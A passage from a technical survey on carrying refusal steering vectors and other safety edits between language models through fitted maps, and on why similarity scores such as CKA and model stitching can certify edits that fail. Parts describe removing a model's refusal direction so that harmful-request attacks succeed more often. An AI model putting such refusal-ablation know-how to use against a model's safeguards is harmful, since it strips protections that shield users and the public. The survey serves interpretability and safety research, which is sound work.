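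Fitting the two maps separately causes a further error. Suppose the two models' versions of a direction both have variance 1 and correlate at 0.8. Least squares gives a slope of 0.8 each way, so mapping to the other model and back returns only 64% of the original. An edit that reads with Qr and subtracts rP would leave 36% of the score in place. Dividing the subtracted amount by rPQr, which is 0.64 here, brings the score to zero. Chen and colleagues reduce the mismatch itself by training both maps together, with a penalty whenever one fails to undo the other.

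Researchers often map only the writing direction and use it for both reading and writing. Armstrong and colleagues do this when they remove refusal. This is reasonable if the aim is to match the native edit, which also reads and writes along one direction, the receiving model's own difference of means. If rP matches that direction, the two edits are identical. But the mapped edit is a different operation from the one in the source model, so side effects measured there may not apply to it.

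### What width and fitting data allow

A linear map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B can only produce vectors in a subspace of at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions, so it cannot produce components in at least 1,280 dimensions. How closely a mapped vector can match Gemma-2-9B's native vector depends on how much of the native vector lies outside that subspace. If a tenth of its squared length does, the highest possible cosine similarity between the two is 0.95, and if half does, it is 0.71.

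An autoencoder degrades more than a single vector because it has to describe everything in the activation. Chen and colleagues transferred one between these two Gemma models, and it left 42% of the variance unexplained, up from 21% in the source model. They attribute this partly to the limited rank. A map from the larger model to the smaller one must instead send at least 1,280 independent directions to zero, so two edits that were distinct in the source model can become the same edit in the receiving one.

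The number of fitting prompts also limits which directions a map can produce. Each vector that a least-squares or ridge map produces is a weighted sum of the receiving model's centred activations on those prompts. The outputs of a map fitted on 512 prompts therefore span at most 511 dimensions, however wide the models are. This is enough to represent a single direction if the activations vary along it.

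The same fact makes a successful transfer harder to interpret. If half the fitting prompts are harmful and half are harmless, the difference between those groups is probably a large part of what the map can produce. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) warns that a flexible map could build the receiving model's own refusal direction this way instead of carrying one over. The study therefore repeated its test with an orthogonal map. Removing the rotated refusal direction made attacks succeed more often in every non-transformer model in the study, while removing a random direction carried through the same map had a much smaller effect.

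The objection still applies to an orthogonal map, since a rotation can send any one direction wherever the fit requires. But an orthogonal map preserves angles, so it can't send many different source directions to the refusal direction. It also maps a direction the same way whether it is used as a probe or a steering vector, which makes the removal test easier to interpret.

### How hard to push

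The length of a carried vector is a poor guide to how strongly to steer with it. In the example, the map doubles a vector along the first entry and halves one along the second. Activations also differ in scale between models. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, a typical activation had a length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma, so a vector of length 4 would steer Llama strongly but have almost no effect on Gemma.

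The usual remedy is to scale the carried vector to length 1 and multiply it by a fraction of the receiving model's typical activation length. This helps, but the right fraction also varies between models. Armstrong's group tested a set of fractions to find the smallest at which each model's own refusal vector made it refuse half of a set of harmless prompts. It was 0.1 for Gemma-2-27B and 0.8 for Llama-3.1-70B. Sadeghi and Becker used 0.1 for Llama and Qwen but 0.01 for Gemma, where 0.1 disturbed neutral text about 100 times as much.

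The likely reason is that most of a Gemma activation's length comes from a component that is the same for every prompt. The variances that Sadeghi and Becker report imply that Gemma's activations vary around their averages by about 10% of their typical length, compared with about 60% for Llama. A steering vector 10% as long as a typical activation is therefore modest in Llama but about as large as the natural spread in Gemma. The fixed component would also enter the offset b, so a vector mapped into Gemma as vP + b could point mostly along that component.

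A better unit of strength is the gap between the average activations of the two groups of prompts that define the behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio define a strength of 1 as the shift that moves the average activation without the behaviour to the average with it. For a carried vector, this means running both groups through the receiving model and measuring the gap along the new direction. Refusal prompts are already sorted into harmful and harmless, so this needs no new labels. In principle, vP already has the right length, but ridge regression shrinks it.

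Some edits set an activation's component along a direction to a fixed level instead of adding a fixed amount. Chen's group steers this way and recomputes the level from examples in the receiving model. Anthropic's Assistant Axis edit acts only when activations leave a normal range, and the limits of that range would also need to be recomputed from examples in the receiving model.

### One direction at every layer

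Researchers usually add a steering vector at only one layer, but Arditi and colleagues' method removes a direction at every layer because later layers can write it back in.

That is a problem for a carried direction, because a map fitted between one pair of layers describes only that pair. One carried direction would work at every layer if a single rotation related the two models' residual streams at all depths, but real models may need a different map at each depth. In that case, rP is right at the layer where the researchers fitted the map and increasingly wrong elsewhere. Researchers can instead fit a map for each layer of the receiving model and carry a separate direction to each. When Armstrong and colleagues did this, the carried directions removed refusal about as well as native directions built layer by layer.

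### Mapping the vector or mapping the activations

A team can compute the carried edit once and install it, or it can run the map while the model generates text. In the second approach, the return map estimates the source activation, the original edit acts on it, and the forward map sends the resulting change back. For a steering vector and affine maps, that change is (h + v)P − hP = vP, so both approaches give the same result and the extra computation gains nothing. For a removal, mapping the activations automatically produces the correct combination of reading and writing directions.

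When an edit is made in the source model's activation space, only the change it produces should be mapped back to the receiving model. Replacing the receiving model's activation with the full round-trip result would also discard everything the source model can't represent. In Chen's experiments, passing Gemma-2-9B's activations through the smaller Gemma and back raised Gemma-2-9B's prediction error by 13%, even without an edit.

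The approaches give different results when the map is curved. If g is the forward map, adding v to h changes the mapped activation by g(h + v) − g(h), which depends on h and so differs from prompt to prompt. Sudakov and colleagues work this way with MATCHA, which maps activations across, applies the steering vector there and maps the change back. A transfer takes them only about 0.06 milliseconds, but h + v may be unlike any activation the map was trained on, and a curved map can behave unpredictably on such inputs. There is also no single vector to inspect or compare with the native one.

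Passing the steering vector v through a curved map is harder to justify. *ExpertSteer* (2025) passes v through the encoder of a trained autoencoder and adds the output to the receiving model's activations. If the encoder is curved or has an offset, its output for v is not the change that adding v to a real activation would produce after mapping. When the two models' activations have the same number of entries, the method skips this mapping and adds v directly, although equal size does not make the entries correspond.

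Curved maps may not improve on linear ones enough to justify the added complexity. Across the 110 model pairs that Armstrong and colleagues studied, a curved map raised R² by only about 0.05 over a linear one. When they used maps fitted on ordinary questions to transfer refusal vectors, the curved and linear maps each recovered 54% of the native effect.

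## CKA and other similarity scores

A similarity score measures how similar two models' activations are as a single number, and researchers can compute it without fitting a map. The best known is centered kernel alignment (CKA). These scores help researchers choose which layers to map, but they can be nearly perfect even when the direction a safety edit needs has no counterpart in the receiving model.

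### How the scores work

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA as a way to compare neural networks. Instead of matching activations directly, it compares how each model relates the prompts to one another. Researchers run the same n prompts through both models, subtract each model's average activation, and stack the results in matrices X and Y with one prompt per row. The product K = XXᵀ is then an n × n table whose entry (i, j) is the dot product of the activations for prompts i and j. It is large when both prompts depart from the average in the same direction. L = YYᵀ is the same table for the other model. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers:

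CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The second form gives the same number from the activation entries rather than from the prompts, and is faster to compute when there are more prompts than activation entries.

CKA stays the same when one model's activations are rotated, reflected, uniformly scaled or shifted by a fixed amount. Rotation and reflection leave every dot product unchanged. Uniform scaling multiplies all the dot products by the same factor, which cancels, and centring removes any fixed shift. The quarter-turned toy model from the first section therefore has a CKA of exactly 1 with the original. The two models' activations can have different numbers of dimensions, as long as both models process the same prompts.

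Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one direction in each model's activation space so that the projections onto the two directions correlate as strongly as possible across prompts. It then finds a second pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is usually the average of these correlations. It doesn't change when either model's activations are transformed by an invertible linear map, even one that stretches some directions more than others. This seems right for transferring edits between models, since a linear map can undo the stretch.

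But CCA needs many more prompts than activation entries. If there are at least as many entries as prompts, any pattern of readings across the prompts matches some direction in the activation space, and every correlation is 1. Sudakov and colleagues had fewer conversations than activation entries, so on their data CCA would almost certainly give every pair of layers a perfect score.

Two variants are meant to make CCA less sensitive to noise. SVCCA (singular vector CCA) first discards the principal directions with the least variance, often keeping enough of the others to account for 99% of the total. This is risky for a safety edit, because the edit's direction may lie in the discarded 1%. Stretching the activations leaves the SVCCA score unchanged only if the same directions are kept. PWCCA (projection-weighted CCA) keeps every direction but gives more weight to those that account for more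 of the activations. These weights depend on individual activation entries, so even a rotation can change the PWCCA score.

Procrustes distance comes from the rotation fit described earlier. Researchers scale each centred matrix to a total size of 1, rotate one as close as possible to the other, and measure the squared distance that remains:

d² = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖*

The term ‖XᵀY‖* is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and 2 means the two sets of activations are completely uncorrelated. The distance is invariant to the same changes as CKA. It requires activations of equal or padded length, as the fit does. Computing it also gives a map, the rotation, which CKA does not provide.

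Mutual nearest neighbours is simpler than CKA. For each prompt, researchers list the k closest prompts in each model, often with k = 10, and the score is the average share of neighbours the two lists have in common. The score depends only on the order of the distances, so it stays the same if one model spaces its prompts quite differently but keeps that order. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that the score can therefore disagree with CKA. If two models rank all distances between prompts identically but one compresses the long distances, every neighbour matches while CKA falls, so the pair can pass a test based on neighbours and fail one based on CKA.

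### What CKA showed in 2019

Kornblith and colleagues tested the scores by training ten image classifiers with the same architecture from different random starting points, so they knew which layers should match. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was the corresponding one. It was 99.3% of the time with CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and between 1.4% and 15.1% with the CCA scores, including SVCCA and PWCCA. Guessing would have been right about 10% of the time.

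CKA also revealed unnecessary layers. When the group made a network eight times deeper by repeating its layers, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. Classifiers trained on each layer confirmed that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

These results explain why CKA became the standard score, but its lead over other methods was specific to those image networks. When the group compared transformers trained from different starting points, all the scores matched layers reasonably well, and one CCA score slightly outperformed linear CKA.

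The same paper also reports that two matched image networks agreed mainly on the directions with the most variance. In the second-to-last layer, which had 64 dimensions, the shared part had about ten, the same as the number of image classes. CKA can therefore match the right layers when the networks share only a small part of what those layers represent, which is a warning for anyone who wants to carry edits between networks.

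### Why a high score can't certify an edit

CKA doesn't produce a map. A value of exactly 1 shows that some rotation, with uniform scaling, relates the two sets of activations, but it doesn't identify the rotation, and researchers still have to fit it. At values below 1, it also matters which directions the models share. Write λᵢ for the variance along the source model's i-th principal direction and uᵢ for the pattern of readings along it across prompts, scaled to length 1. Write μⱼ and vⱼ for the same quantities in the receiving model. Then

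CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

CKA weights each match between directions by the product of their variances, so a direction with a tenth of the variance in both models counts a hundredth as much.

Suppose the source model's activations vary along three uncorrelated axes with variances 10, 5 and 1. The receiving model has the first two axes but lacks the third, which is the one the safety edit uses. CKA is then

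(10² + 5²) / (√(10² + 5² + 1²) × √(10² + 5²)) = √(125/126) ≈ 0.996

The best linear fit from the receiving model back to the source explains 15/16, or 94%, of the variance. The fit from the source to the receiving model, which is the direction used to carry steering vectors, explains all of the variance because the receiving model has only two axes to predict. But this map sends the third axis to zero, so it can't carry the edit at all, and a better fitting method wouldn't help.

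Conversely, in the stretching example used earlier, CKA is only 0.75 even though a linear map carries every steering vector over exactly. The table compares these two cases with another, in which the receiving model does have a third axis with variance 1 but uses it for something unrelated.

| Receiving model | Linear CKA | Mean CCA correlation | Squared Procrustes distance | Does the edit carry over? |
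|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched copy | 0.75 | 1 | 0.29 | Yes, exactly |
| Third axis missing | 0.996 | 1 | 0.06 | No |
| Third axis unrelated | 0.992 | 0.67 | 0.13 | No |

CKA and Procrustes distance both rank the pair that works as less similar than the two that fail. CCA gives a perfect score to the working pair but also to one of the failing pairs, because it counts only as many correlations as the narrower model has dimensions.

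Neighbour overlap would probably fall noticeably here, because with only three axes, the third clearly affects which prompts are closest. In a model with thousands of dimensions, losing one direction would hardly change the overlap, for the same reason that retrieval scores can miss such a loss.

Transformers make this worse because a few of their activation entries can be far larger than the rest. Centring removes the effect of entries that are large but constant, but not of an entry that varies widely, for instance by spiking at the first token of every text. Suppose one entry has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 4,000 each have a standard deviation of 1. If two models agree on the large entry and on nothing else, their CKA is about 0.99996 with enough prompts. The best linear map explains 71% of the variance, which at least gives some sign that the models differ.

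### Changes in behaviour that the scores miss

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt checked whether this weakness matters in a real language model in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). They took activations from BERT, an early transformer with 768 entries per activation, and deleted principal directions one at a time, starting with the smallest. At each step they trained a probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They also measured the distance between two BERT models that differed only in their random starting point, and treated any smaller distance as undetectable.

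In BERT's last layer, CKA didn't change detectably until 97% of the directions had been deleted, leaving about 23 of 768. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. Procrustes distance crossed its threshold with about 85% of directions deleted, when the probe's accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA with about 55% deleted, when it was 75%.

PWCCA is so sensitive to random variation that it is a poor guide to which layers correspond. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different initial weights than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

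In a broader test, Ding and colleagues built collections of models or layers, picked the most accurate one in each as a reference, and measured how much the others differed from it in activations and in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlation between the two differences. A value of 1 would mean that the similarity score ranked the models or layers exactly by how much their accuracy differed from the reference's.

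| What varied | Behaviour measured | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and starting point | Sentiment probe | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Deleted directions and starting point | Sentiment probe | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning run | Accuracy on sentences that defeat word-overlap shortcuts | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
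| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

CKA was best at telling layers apart, which fits its 2019 results. All three scores did badly in the last two rows, where the researchers computed similarity on ordinary sentences and tested behaviour on unusual ones. A team editing refusal behaviour faces much the same problem if it computes CKA on general text and then relies on the edit for harmful requests.

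Some theory does connect similarity with behaviour. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, studied stitching, which means running the first part of one model into the last part of another through a fitted layer. Let R be the receiving model's own average squared error on a task, and let A be the variance in its activations that the best linear map from the source leaves unexplained. Let κ limit how fast the output of the later layers can change, so that moving an activation by one unit moves the output by at most κ. Their bound on the error of the stitched model can be written as

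stitched error ≤ (√R + κ√A)²

With R = 0.04, A = 0.01 and κ = 1, the stitched error is at most 0.09. With κ = 10 the upper bound rises to 1.44, which is too loose to be useful. The later layers of a large transformer may well have a high κ. A is closer to 1 − R², the fraction of variance left unexplained, than to CKA.

A more basic limitation for safety edits is that the bound covers only the average error on unedited inputs. In the three-axis example A is zero, so the bound guarantees perfect stitching between two models that can't share the edit. Insulla and colleagues also note that good alignment implies good stitching but not the reverse, so two models with a low score may still stitch well.

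### Moving a few points

CKA can also change drastically when almost nothing about the activations has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when someone copies a set of activations, leaves a share ρ of them in place, and shifts the rest by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

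ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² × √D

where m is the average of the activations left in place, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the original activations, and D is the effective number of dimensions, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². After centring, shifting everything except one point is equivalent to shifting that one point the other way. So with 10,000 activations, D = 100 and an outlier of typical length, moving a single point far enough brings CKA down to about 0.001. The dot products that involve the distant point swamp all the others in the copy's table.

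The group confirmed this on an image classifier. They moved some of its last-layer activations in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and modified activations fell to nearly zero, although the same linear classifier still sorted more than 90% of each set correctly. Moving one activation out of tens of thousands also lowered CKA, but only when the shift was very large.

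They could also raise the score. They retrained the classifier to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its layers. Its accuracy was 85.9% at the start, 85.5% after they made all the layers look alike, and 85.4% after they made them look as different as possible. They also produced networks whose grids of layer-by-layer CKA values formed pictures of a carrot and a Christmas tree, with accuracy above 85% each time. Retraining the network to make its layers look alike had shifted a group of activations from a single class, much as the theorem would suggest.

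Very different networks also had high similarity scores without any manipulation. Early layers of a normally trained classifier had fairly high CKA with those of an untrained network and of a network that had memorised random labels. The filters in these layers looked completely different, and probes showed that they weren't equally useful.

Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter the shifts they studied, and that caution matters most when nobody knows how a model was produced. A team transferring an edit to a downloaded model is often in this position.

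One solution is to use only the order of distances. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) repeats this kind of test on random data and on activations from an image transformer, changing only 2% of the points. It proves that the effect of outliers on its rank-based scores depends only on their share of the points, not on how far away they are. This solves the outlier problem but is a drawback for safety work. If 2% of a test set is harmful requests, and two models disagree only about those, a score with this guarantee will stay close to 1.

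### Too few prompts, or the wrong ones

Ordinary CKA is too high when there are few prompts relative to the number of dimensions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes how CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random matrices as the number of dimensions grows. For two independent sets of random noise, CKA is roughly d/(n + d), where n is the number of prompts and d is the number of dimensions in each set. With 1,030 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.80. The bias is smaller for real activations because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions, so the effective number of dimensions, D, replaces d in the formula. If D is 100, unrelated activations would score about 0.09.

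Much of this bias comes from the diagonals of K and L, which compare each prompt with itself and are positive in any model. Debiased CKA leaves them out and corrects for their absence. It ranges from −1 to 1 and averages about 0 for unrelated activations. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) tested both versions on activations from language models. Adding random noise or scrambling the correspondence between prompts raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA, although either change should lower a similarity score. The same study found that neighbour overlap is sensitive to the choice of k and to small test sets.

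*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) adds a correction for when researchers record only some of the neurons. The correction matters for brain recordings, but anyone with a language model's weights can record the whole activation.

A more general remedy is to measure the chance level directly. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the prompts in one model so they no longer match those in the other, recompute the score, and repeat this 200 times. They take the value τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed and rescale the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), with negative results set to 0. If τ is 0.80, for example, a CKA of 0.85 becomes a calibrated score of only 0.25. The method works for any similarity score. It matters least for neighbour overlap, whose chance level is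 k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 with k = 10 and 1,024 prompts, however many dimensions the activations have.

Searching for the best pair of layers inflates scores further. A 16-layer model and a 36-layer model have 576 pairs of layers, and the highest of 576 chance scores will be well above the average. Gröger and colleagues handle this by applying each shuffle to all layers at once and recording the highest score across all layer pairs. The real maximum then has to exceed the shuffled maxima.

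They used the method to re-examine a well-known claim that vision and language models become more alike as they improve. Across 204 pairs of models, calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that better models are more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in the distances between those inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* cautions that this contrast may depend partly on how the group calibrated the maximum over layers. Two language models given the same text probably have more in common than a vision model and a language model, so these figures shouldn't be applied directly to maps between chat models.

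Debiasing and calibration don't address the choice of prompts. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) computed CKA for every pair among 64 vision models on 23 sets of images. It then correlated the pairs' scores between every two image sets, and the correlations averaged 0.756 with a standard deviation of 0.124. Pairs that are relatively similar on one set tend to be relatively similar on another, but there are many exceptions, and medical and aircraft images often ordered the pairs differently from the rest. CKA tracked differences in accuracy closely on sets covering a single subject, such as flowers, but only weakly on the broad ImageNet collection, where many pairs of models did well despite low similarity.

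The three-axis example shows how much the choice of prompts can affect CKA. Suppose the third axis represents harmfulness, and researchers switch from general text to a set of prompts that is half harmful and half harmless, which raises the variance along that axis from 1 to 10. CKA drops from 0.996 to √(125/225), or about 0.75, although neither model has changed. The drop is informative, but a score of 0.75 alone would not be, because the stretched copy has the same score even though it carries every edit perfectly.

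### Choosing layers and rejecting poor pairs

Similarity scores are good for narrowing down the layer pairs before anyone fits a map. A team can compute debiased CKA for all 576 pairs from one set of recorded activations, whereas fitting and testing a map for each pair would take far longer. It makes sense to keep several of the highest-scoring pairs, since neighbouring layers often have similar scores and small differences between them may be noise. Neighbour overlap is a useful second check because outliers affect it less. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) evaluates CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance alongside stitching, another way to compare layers.

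Despite CKA's popularity, there is limited evidence for using it this way in language models. The 99.3% result came from image networks with identical architectures. Sudakov and colleagues got a poor result with CKA, but it is inconclusive here because they blended layers instead of picking the best one. To guard against a poor choice of layers, a team can fit maps for the few layer pairs with the highest CKA scores, plus the pair at equal relative depth, and compare how well the edit works through each map.

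The cutoff for rejecting a pair of models should be low. If the best score across all layers is no higher than the best scores from shuffled prompts, there is little reason to expect a linear map to work, and the team can try a different source model or collect more prompts. A stricter cutoff, such as 0.9, would reject the stretched copy and accept both pairs in which the edit fails. It also helps to compute the score twice, once on general text and once on a balanced set of harmful and harmless requests with similar wording. A pair that scores well on the first and much worse on the second may lack a shared representation of harmfulness, and the team should find that out before starting the edit.

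## Model stitching and why it can mislead

Model stitching tests whether one model can use another's activations, whereas similarity scores only compare recorded activations. It passes the output of the source model's early layers through a fitted layer and into the receiving model's later layers. If the combined model performs about as well as the receiving model did alone, the later layers can evidently use the activations they receive. But a stitched model can perform well even when the fitted layer has matched very little of what the two models represent.

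### How stitching began

Let G be the layers of the receiving model after the stitch, and let A_S(x) again be the source model's activation. The stitched model computes G(T(A_S(x))), where T is the stitching layer. Researchers fit only T and leave both models' weights unchanged.

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the method to find out whether two image networks capture the same information in different forms. They noted that the existence of a map isn't enough to show this. If the source model's early layers lose no information, some function can always recover the image from their activations and then compute the other network's activations from it. The form of the map therefore matters, and most later work requires T to be affine.

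Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used stitching to measure similarity between representations. Their stitching penalty is the stitched model's error minus the receiving model's own error. Image classifiers trained from different random starting points had penalties of at most 3 percentage points at every layer. To check that the stitching layer T alone didn't explain these low penalties, they also stitched in the early layers of an untrained network, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers.

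The penalty is easier to interpret than a similarity score because it is in units of error. Useless features also don't affect it. Appending 1,000 random numbers to every activation vector lowers CKA, but a stitching layer can discard them. In one comparison between a network trained with labels and one trained mostly without them, CKA varied from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers while the penalty never exceeded 3 points.

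Stitching can also improve a model. A classifier trained on 10,000 images got better when Bansal and colleagues replaced its early layers with those of a network trained on 25,000. They concluded that good networks learn similar representations and that better networks learn better versions of them. Later experiments cast doubt on whether stitching can support that conclusion.

### Two ways to fit the stitching layer

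Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, named the two main ways to fit T:

Task loss matching: minimise over T the average of L(G(T(A_S(x))), y)

Direct matching: minimise over T the average of ‖T(A_S(x)) − A_R(x)‖²

L is the loss on a task, such as classifying images, and y is either the correct answer or the receiving model's own answer. A_R(x) is the receiving model's real activation. Direct matching is a least-squares fit, so any map fitted that way becomes a stitching layer when the receiving model is run on its output.

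The first formula omits A_R(x), so under task loss matching, any activation that leads the later layers to the right answer scores well, even one the receiving model would never produce. Direct matching omits G from its formula, so it penalizes an error that has no effect on the later layers' output as much as an equally large error that ruins it.

Csiszárik's group compared task loss matching with direct matching by stitching image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. ResNet-20 networks kept almost all their accuracy with task loss matching, but with direct matching their accuracy collapsed at several layers. The group also started task loss matching from the least-squares solution and tracked R² during the fit. Performance improved while R² fell. Some drop was unavoidable because the least-squares solution has the highest possible R², but the result shows that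 the fit gained performance by moving away from the receiving model's real activations.

This freedom is a serious problem for a safety edit. Suppose two models have identical two-number activations, so the correct map is the identity. On ordinary prompts, the later layers use only the sign of the first number to determine the answer. The second number matters only for harmful requests, and the refusal vector is (0, 1).

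Direct matching finds the identity as long as the numbers vary independently across prompts. Task loss matching on ordinary prompts doesn't train the weights that produce the second output, so they keep their starting values. If those values were random, the refusal vector might come out as roughly (0, 0.3) or (0, −0.8), and the second of these pushes the model away from refusing. The stitched model would do equally well on the task either way. Task loss matching would also tend to inflate the first number, because the usual classification loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in correct answers.

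*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves a general version of this point. Minimising the usual classification loss is equivalent to minimising the information about the answer y that the receiving model's activations contain but the allowed stitching layers can't extract from the source model's activations. A perfect stitch therefore shows that the source model has the information this one task needs. It doesn't show whether the two models share other information or whether stitching works in the opposite direction.

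### Stitching language models

Chen and colleagues stitched pairs of language models from the same family. They used direct matching because training on next-token predictions would have meant running gradients back through the later layers of both models, which is expensive. They fitted two affine maps at once: U, from the smaller model up to the larger one, and D, from the larger one back down. With h for the smaller model's activation and k for the larger model's activation at the same token, the loss is

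‖U(h) − k‖² + ‖D(k) − h‖² + α‖D(U(h)) − h‖² + α‖U(D(k)) − k‖²

where each squared error is an average over the entries. The last two terms are the inversion penalty mentioned earlier, for maps that don't undo each other. The group set α to 1 after trying several values, and fitted the maps on 180,000 samples of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

The table gives next-token prediction loss, where lower is better. The percentages compare each stitched model with the model that supplies its later layers.

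| Route | Pythia 70M and 160M | GPT-2 small and medium | Gemma-2-2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model alone | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| Larger model alone | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Smaller into larger | 3.99 (+27%) | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.28 (+39%) |
| Larger into smaller | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.35 (+9%) | 2.73 (+8%) |
| Smaller, up and back | 3.62 (+<1%) | 3.07 (+<1%) | 2.53 (+<1%) |
| Larger, down and back | 3.29 (+5%) | 2.81 (+1%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

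Chen's group describe the stitched models as close to the originals and say the weaker model limits their performance. This fits GPT-2, where the small model stitched into the medium one does about as well as the small model alone. It doesn't fit Gemma, where the stitched loss of 3.28 is worse than either model's own. Perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, rises from about 11 for Gemma-2-9B alone to about 27 for the stitched model, compared with about 12 for Gemma-2-2B alone. The smaller model's limits can't explain that gap, so the map or the choice of layers must have lost something that the smaller model had.

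The round trip from the smaller model ("up and back") is a weak test of either map, although its result looks much better, at less than 1% in every pair. The activation goes from the smaller model through both maps and back into the smaller model. The larger model's layers never process it, so the two maps only need to undo each other to do well on this test.

The rotated toy model from the first section shows how badly this can mislead. The correct map is a quarter turn that takes the refusal vector (3, 4) to (−4, 3). Suppose a team instead fitted a quarter turn in the other direction, which takes (3, 4) to (4, −3), and paired it with its inverse. The round trip would return every activation exactly to where it started. But (4, −3) is the opposite of the correct vector, and adding it would make the receiving model less likely to refuse. The one-way terms in Chen's loss guard against such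 a map during fitting, so they are also the ones to check afterwards.

Mapping activations from the narrower model to the wider one and back is also easier than starting from the wider model, because a round trip from the wider model has to pass through the narrower one. A poor round-trip result is still useful because it shows that the two maps together lose information.

Two models that share their starting weights may not need a fitted layer. *Represented but misread* (2026) combined lower layers from a base language model with upper layers from its fine-tuned version, and vice versa, passing the activations across unchanged. Every combination produced fluent text, with perplexities of 6.0 to 6.7 for the Apertus models and 8.2 to 9.4 for the OLMo 2 models. But a base model and its fine-tuned version can both write fluently and still behave quite differently, so fluent text from a stitched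 model doesn't show which behaviours have survived.

### One map, very different results

Steering experiments by Chen and colleagues show why no single stitching score is enough to validate an edit. For each of 20 European languages, the researchers built a vector from the difference between average activations on that language and on English. They transferred the vectors between the two Gemma models and counted how often the steered model answered English prompts in the target language, which it almost never did without steering.

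| Language | 2B, native | 2B, carried from 9B | 9B, native | 9B, carried from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |

The same map from 2B to 9B preserved the German vector almost perfectly and lost nearly all of the Greek one, so its stitching loss of 3.28 could not distinguish between them. Relying on stitching loss would have meant wrongly rejecting the German vector because the stitched model predicted text poorly, and wrongly trusting the Czech vector from 9B to 2B, where the loss rose by only 8%. Vectors for languages more common in web text generally transferred better.

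The carried vector far outperforms the native one in the French row, probably because of a problem with the native one. In Gemma-2-9B, native vectors for nine languages produced the target language at most 9% of the time. These nine, from French to Romanian, are consecutive when the 20 languages are sorted by their two-letter codes. This suggests an error in the native run more than a fact about the languages, especially as carried vectors for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese worked 53–69% of the time.

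Across all 20 languages, vectors transferred from the 2B model to the 9B model average 22% and native 9B vectors average 32%, so the transferred vectors recover about 70% of the native rate. Without the nine suspect languages, the averages are 18% and 54%, and recovery falls to about a third. Recovery means little unless the native edit works, so it helps to report both rates as well as their ratio.

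Transferring vectors for instructions about answer format worked less well, particularly from the smaller chat model to the larger one. The transferred vectors sometimes matched native ones but never beat them. Chen's group suspect that the map handled the chat format's special tokens badly, because the vectors came from the last token of a chat-formatted prompt and those special tokens don't occur in OpenWebText. Some instructions also had only about ten pairs of examples, so their vectors were noisy even before the transfer. Refusal vectors usually come from chat-formatted prompts too, so the problem with special tokens could also affect them.

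Other results were more encouraging. Probes that used the whole activation, when transferred from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M, were on average nearly as accurate as probes trained on the 160M model. Probes that used only a few sparse autoencoder features usually beat chance without retraining, but did poorly on code and on identifying languages. Starting from a transferred autoencoder instead of training one from scratch cut the computation needed to reach about 90% explained variance by 30–50%.

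In GPT-2, features that respond to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while those that respond to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. A safety edit usually targets meaning, so an average over features is again a poor guide. A transferred feature can also gain a new effect while keeping its original one. One feature still switched off an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, but in the larger model it also appeared to switch on another head.

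### Stitches that work for the wrong reason

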